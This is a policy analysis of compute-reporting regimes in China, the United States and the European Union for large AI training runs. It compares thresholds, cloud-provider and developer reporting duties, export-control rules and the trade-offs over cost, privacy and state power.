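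No published case shows Chinese officials using compute records to find a training run. When they have wanted to know about advanced models, they seem to have asked the companies. Potkin (2026), in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, reported in July that the authorities had met with leading technology companies about restricting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. The same month, officials reportedly made companies explain how many H200 chips they needed and why.

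The authorities can find out who is training a large model by asking, because few companies are able to do it. A training run of 10^25 operations costs at least tens of millions of yuan, and most organizations that can pay for one are already well known to the government. The network's records would be most useful if an unfamiliar company rented a large cluster or a familiar one gave a false answer. In the second case, officials would need records that the company hadn't written itself.

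## How this compares with reporting in the United States and Europe

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule requiring cloud companies to tell the government when a customer trains a large model. The US government proposed one for foreign customers only in January 2024 but never finalized it. The rules in force mostly apply to AI developers or chip exporters. The EU keeps an energy database of data centers, which is the nearest Western equivalent to China's facility register.

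### A proposal to report foreign customers

The nearest American equivalent to Xiamen's customer lists was *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It would have required US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and to verify the identity of foreign customers. For a corporate customer, they would also have had to identify anyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25 percent of it.

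A cloud company would then have had 15 days to report any deal that could lead to a foreign customer training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Besides naming the customer and its ultimate owner, the report would have included:

- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and completion dates
- the model of the main AI chips
- how the customer protects its trained models, and any serious security breaches in the previous four years

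Xiamen's form has no field for the first two items. Officials would also have received the American report around the time of the deal, early enough to ask questions before training finished.

The drafters tried to close several loopholes. American cloud companies would have had to collect the same reports from foreign resellers and cut off any that refused. If a company trained a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building, the company would have had to report it, not the building's owner. Cloud credits given as part of an investment would have counted as a deal, and so would a project that grew past the threshold after training began. A company could not have avoided the duty by deliberately not asking what its customer was doing. Willful violations would have carried up to 20 years in prison.

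The bureau hadn't yet set the threshold, which it planned to publish separately. The threshold might have included an amount of training compute. American customers were exempt from the training reports. The definition of a US provider also left out foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese company could have rented from an American cloud company's Singapore subsidiary without triggering a report, unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller.

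*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still lists the rule as proposed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks are based on an order from January 2021, so a later administration could revive them more easily than the reports.

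### What Washington asked of developers

The 2023 order also told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of powerful models and owners of very large computing clusters. Developers had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results, and cluster owners had to report the location and computing power of their machines. The department collected some of this information. According to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, the department sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to.

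A proposed rule of September 2024 would have made the reporting regular. Every quarter, a company would have had to email the department if it was doing either of these things or planned to within six months:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring or building a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and internal links faster than 300 gigabits per second

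The department would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. Officials thought that between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds at the time. Neither trigger would have required a cloud company to name its customers, because a developer that rented chips would have reported its own training.

The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second (100,000 PFLOPS) is about 800 times what a site at China's 250-kilowatt threshold could support at 16-bit precision. The proposal didn't specify a precision, which would have mattered for clusters near the threshold. An American campus the size of Huawei's at Horinger would have been above it at 8-bit precision and below it at 16-bit.

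The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to survey industries that matter to national defense. Officials wanted to know whether they should "stimulate development" of powerful models and whether the models were safe and secure. American reporting on AI was therefore partly industrial policy too, though it started with the companies most likely to build a powerful model.

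This proposal has not become law either. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* lists it as proposed. A president could still order another survey under the Defense Production Act without waiting for Congress.

### Export rules that reveal customers

The federal measures that took effect in 2026 concern who gets access to American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made H200 exports to China possible in January. An exporter applying for a license must list the chips' remote users who are located or headquartered in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, and describe how the buyer screens its customers. The buyer's facility must limit who can rent the chips, including for training and inference.

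If a Chinese data center buys H200s legally, the US government may therefore receive a list of its remote customers that China's national agencies may not have. However, the list dates from the application, so it omits later customers. It also covers few chips, because deliveries were small and Nvidia stopped them in November.

A second rule, in force since November 19, 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Until then, American export controls did not stop foreign data centers from renting chips to companies that couldn't import them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export.

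The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center that will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters and data centers have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. (The official text refers to "super intelligence" chips instead of AI chips, following an executive order.)

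Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. At 16-bit precision, the threshold is 750 PFLOPS, or about 760 H100s. A developer with that much compute, running at 40 percent of its rated speed, would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations.

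Splitting the work among several data centers would do little to avoid the rule, which adds together facilities that are networked to share work. The chips in a single training run have to be networked. The rule also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already had Chinese customers must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or risk losing future chip supplies. Washington should learn a good deal from the license applications about the overseas training that China's own facility records don't cover.

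The rule exempts chips used for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. A data center might find it hard to check a claim to this exemption, because the same chips can also train a language model. The rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it also seems to leave out a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The 2024 cloud proposal would have covered that company.

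### State laws and drafts in Congress

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't require developers to report the start of a training run, the amount of compute or the name of a cloud supplier.

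New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states that have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models.

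Congress may override these laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. To use that power well, officials would need to know about a model before its release, which the state laws don't guarantee.

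### What the European Union collects

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 also puts its duties on developers, which it calls "providers" (of models, not compute). A developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, because the Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk". The developer can argue that its model doesn't, but it must still notify the Commission.

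The notice is due within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of the developer learning that it will. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate the total before a large pre-training run begins, so it could learn of a model before training starts. However, the Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, and a developer could cite this to justify notifying later.

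Developers also have to document the compute used for training, the training time, the energy consumed, the number of parameters and information about the training data, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office if it asks. An official could check the compute figure against the number of parameters and the amount of data. Under the guidelines, this duty starts at roughly 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the notification threshold. Open-source models below 10^25 operations are mostly exempt.

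The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The duties apply to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. The European Commission can therefore ask a Chinese developer how much compute it used to train a model, which China's internet regulator may not ask, judging by Guangzhou's filing guide. No cloud company has to confirm the figure, so if a developer reported 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that took twice as many to train, the Commission would have to find the error in the developer's own documents or by studying the model.

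The EU collects separate records on data centers under its energy-efficiency rules. Those with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report once a year to a European database, either directly or through a national system. They report their location, owner, operator, energy and water use, and some measures of server and storage capacity, but not how many AI chips they have or who their customers are. The public sees only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole.

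China's register starts at half that size, and the 2025 survey asked for chip counts, so the Chinese records are much better for working out where a large model could be trained. The European database and the Chinese register are about equally weak as evidence of whether anyone has trained one.

### The rules side by side

| System | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Customer's name | Information on training | Status in December 2026 |
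|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: facility register and surveys | Data-center companies to MIIT and other agencies | More than 100 standard racks (250 kW) for the register | No | None | In use |
| China: Xiamen's platform | Computing centers to the city | Connection to the platform | Yes | Hourly chip use, but no training field | Specification issued; unclear if compulsory |
| US: 2023 executive order | Developers and cluster owners to the Commerce Department | 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 per second | No | Plans, security, safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
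| US: January 2024 proposal | Cloud companies to the Commerce Department | Foreign customer training a large model; threshold not set | Yes | Operations, dates, chip model | Not finalized |
| US: September 2024 proposal | Developers and cluster owners to the Commerce Department | Same figures as the 2023 order | No | Plans, security, safety tests | Not finalized |
| US: H200 license rule | Exporters to the Commerce Department | Export to China or Macau | Yes, for listed remote users | How the buyer controls access | In force |
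| US: remote-access rule | Exporters and data centers, through license applications | About 750 PFLOPS for companies from embargoed countries | Ownership checks required | No separate training report | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| California: SB 53 | Developers to the public and a state office | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | No | Safety practices, incidents | In force |
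| New York: RAISE Act | Developers to the public and a state office | Similar to California's | No | Safety practices, incidents | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU: AI Act notification | Developers to the Commission | 10^25 operations | No | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | In force |
| EU: AI Act documentation | Developers to the AI Office, on request | General-purpose model, roughly 10^23 operations | No | Compute, time, energy, parameters, data | In force |
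| EU: energy database | Data centers to a national or European database | 500 kW | No | None | In force |

The reporting differs because the governments had different aims. Chinese planners wanted to find idle machines and decide where to build more, so they started by collecting data on facilities and capacity. They added data on customers where a city wanted to promote AI in local industry or pay out subsidies. European and Californian legislators worried about what a powerful model might do, so their rules focus first on its developer, wherever the chips are. The US federal government has concentrated on keeping American chips from foreign rivals, so its rules mainly concern the customer's nationality.

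These starting points leave different gaps. China's records can include a large cluster that has never trained a model but omit a model trained in Thailand. The EU's rules cover a model sold in Europe wherever it was trained, but the Commission may never learn of a model that a company keeps in-house. The American export rules could apply to a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia but not to an American company with 100,000 in Texas.

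### One training run under three systems

Suppose an AI developer rents 40,000 PFLOPS of chips, equivalent to about 40,000 H100s. It signs the contract on January 10, trains from March 1 to May 29, and releases the model on September 1. At 40 percent of rated speed, the training run takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The run passes the European threshold on March 8 and the American one on May 12.

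The table shows what each government would learn if the chips were on its own territory and the developer released the model there. The entries for China are for a hypothetical city with Xiamen's reporting system but about 15 times Xiamen's public computing capacity. The last column shows the result if both 2024 proposals had become law, with a threshold of 10^26 operations for the cloud rule.

| Time | China | European Union | US rules in force | US with the 2024 proposals |
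|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | City can receive the contract and the customer's name | Notice due by about January 24 if the developer already knows the run's size | Nothing about the run | Developer's notice on January 15; cloud company's report by January 25 if the customer is foreign |
| March to May | City receives hourly chip use, a day late; national platform may see busy machines | Commission can ask for documents | California hears of any critical incident | Developer answers questions and sends another notice on April 15 |
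| June to September | Internet regulator tests the model before release | Documentation on request | California developer report published at release | Developer's notice on July 15 |
| Later | Voucher office may receive details, if the developer applies | Data center's energy report the following May | Incident reports | Further quarterly notices |

The EU would probably be the first to get an estimate of the run's total size, if the developer followed the guidelines. The Chinese city would have far better evidence of the chips' daily activity, but someone would have to notice the pattern and work out the total. Under the rules now in force, the US government might learn nothing about the run from official reports, though a model this large would be hard to keep secret within the industry.

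Together, the 2024 proposals would have produced the most complete record when the customer was foreign, because both the developer and the cloud company would have reported the same training run. If the developer had estimated 9 × 10^25 operations and the cloud company 1.2 × 10^26, officials could have seen the discrepancy and asked the companies about it. For an American customer, only the developer would have reported.

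Which government sees the run depends on its size, who the developer is, and where the chips are. A run a tenth of the size would still need a European notice but would fall below every American threshold for developers. The Chinese records would look much the same, since they don't depend on the run's size. If the developer were Chinese and the chips were in Malaysia, the November export rule would require a license even for the smaller run. Beijing's facility records would contain nothing about it, and the Commission would hear about it only if the developer planned to offer the model in Europe.

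The September 2024 proposal would still have covered the run if the developer owned its chips, because the proposal applied to developers as well as cluster owners. Xiamen's platform would probably miss the run.

### Arguments over provider reporting

The best argument for making compute suppliers report is that their records can contradict a developer's. A company that wants to hide a training run can leave it out of its own filings, but its cloud supplier has separate bills and machine logs. The European system has no such check, and China has one only where a city collects customer data or a reseller's records can be compared with a computing center's. The Bureau of Industry and Security also said the September 2024 proposal, which covered developers and cluster owners, would help it learn whether models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard to misuse.

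Companies objected to the cost of the cloud rule. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked for comments on an early version, which covered identity checks but not training reports, and most respondents expected compliance to be expensive. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that the rule would cost companies something, but it let them design their own checks, allowed resellers to use a larger company's system, and offered exemptions to companies with good programs against abuse. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, and that each would spend about $1,806 just to read and understand it, mostly on ten hours of a lawyer's time.

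Reporting only the largest training runs should take much less work than checking every customer. The Federal Register notice for the September 2024 proposal estimated 5,000 hours of work a year for all companies combined. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person. Xiamen's platform would need far more data, collecting 2,160 hourly sets of readings on a single customer during a 90-day run, although software can send them automatically once someone has set it up.

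The 2021 proposal also included a power to restrict accounts from particular countries or customers, and some respondents warned that American cloud companies would lose foreign customers to suppliers elsewhere. An export rule partly addresses this concern because it also applies to chips in foreign data centers. But it can't stop customers from moving to Chinese chips, as Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to do.

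Trade secrets are a more serious problem. A competitor who saw a report with a start date, a chip count and an estimate of total compute could work out roughly when a new model will arrive and how large it will be. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and promised to treat it as confidential under the Defense Production Act, but it planned to receive the first notices by ordinary email. Secrecy has limits in China too, since Shanghai publishes its energy-inspection lists. A government could reduce the damage from a leak by asking for compute in broad bands, such as 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and requesting exact figures only in follow-up questions. But broad bands would make false reports harder to spot.

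The privacy objection applies more to identity checks than to training reports. To find foreign customers, the 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies collect addresses, payment details and IP addresses from everyone who wanted an account, including people renting one small server. Respondents cited European and Californian privacy law, and the bureau replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. That may be legally correct, but it doesn't explain why a rule about very large training runs needs data on small customers. A rule limited to customers with thousands of chips would mostly affect companies and universities.

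Critics of state power are right that officials could use a record of who is training large models to decide who may train them, and better data protection wouldn't prevent that. Under Beijing's H200 permits and the American remote-access rule, officials already use information from companies to decide who gets chips. Supporters of reporting can reply that a duty to report doesn't give officials a veto, and that legislators can require a separate law before officials get one. They can add that governments without such records have still restricted compute, often with blunter rules aimed at whole countries. Their reply is more convincing where courts and legislators can limit how officials use the records. Companies have less protection in China, where the state also owns some of the largest suppliers.

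How well reporting would work is also uncertain. Some commenters in 2021 thought skilled attackers would get around identity checks. A large training run is harder to disguise than a stolen credit card, but a developer could still disguise one by using resellers or subsidiaries. The 2024 proposal addressed both by requiring reports from resellers and the names of ultimate owners.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a submission from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to using compute thresholds. Such thresholds do miss models that become powerful through fine-tuning or by using more compute when they answer. A regulator could lower the threshold, but would then receive many reports about ordinary models. A threshold is therefore better for deciding whom officials should question than for deciding which models are dangerous.

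The case for a narrow reporting rule is fairly strong on cost and privacy. Suppliers already know which customers rent thousands of chips, and one report per large run would reveal little about anyone else. The dispute over state power is harder to settle, and a narrow rule would not cover developers that own their clusters unless they had to report too.

### China's records and international verification

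No well-known proposal for provider reporting or international verification seems to build on China's facility register or city platforms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers what inspectors would need to check. A future agreement could start from China's records, for example by having each government declare its data centers above 1 megawatt. China and the EU already collect enough information to draw up such a list. The United States would have more work to do, because none of the American rules in the table creates one.

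A declaration would still need outside checks, since data-center owners supply most of the information in the Chinese and European records. Inspectors could compare the list with satellite images and electricity bills, then visit the sites that didn't match. To check for training, they would also need job logs like those Shanghai requests from voucher applicants. These logs would have to cover every large cluster and come directly from the operator's systems.

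Confidentiality rules would make it harder for governments to share this information. The Defense Production Act bars officials from disclosing what companies submit unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. The EU keeps data on individual sites confidential. If Chinese officials handed over a list of foreign chips, they would expose some of the owners to American sanctions. Governments might find it easier to begin by sharing each site's location and power use, but not its chips or customers.
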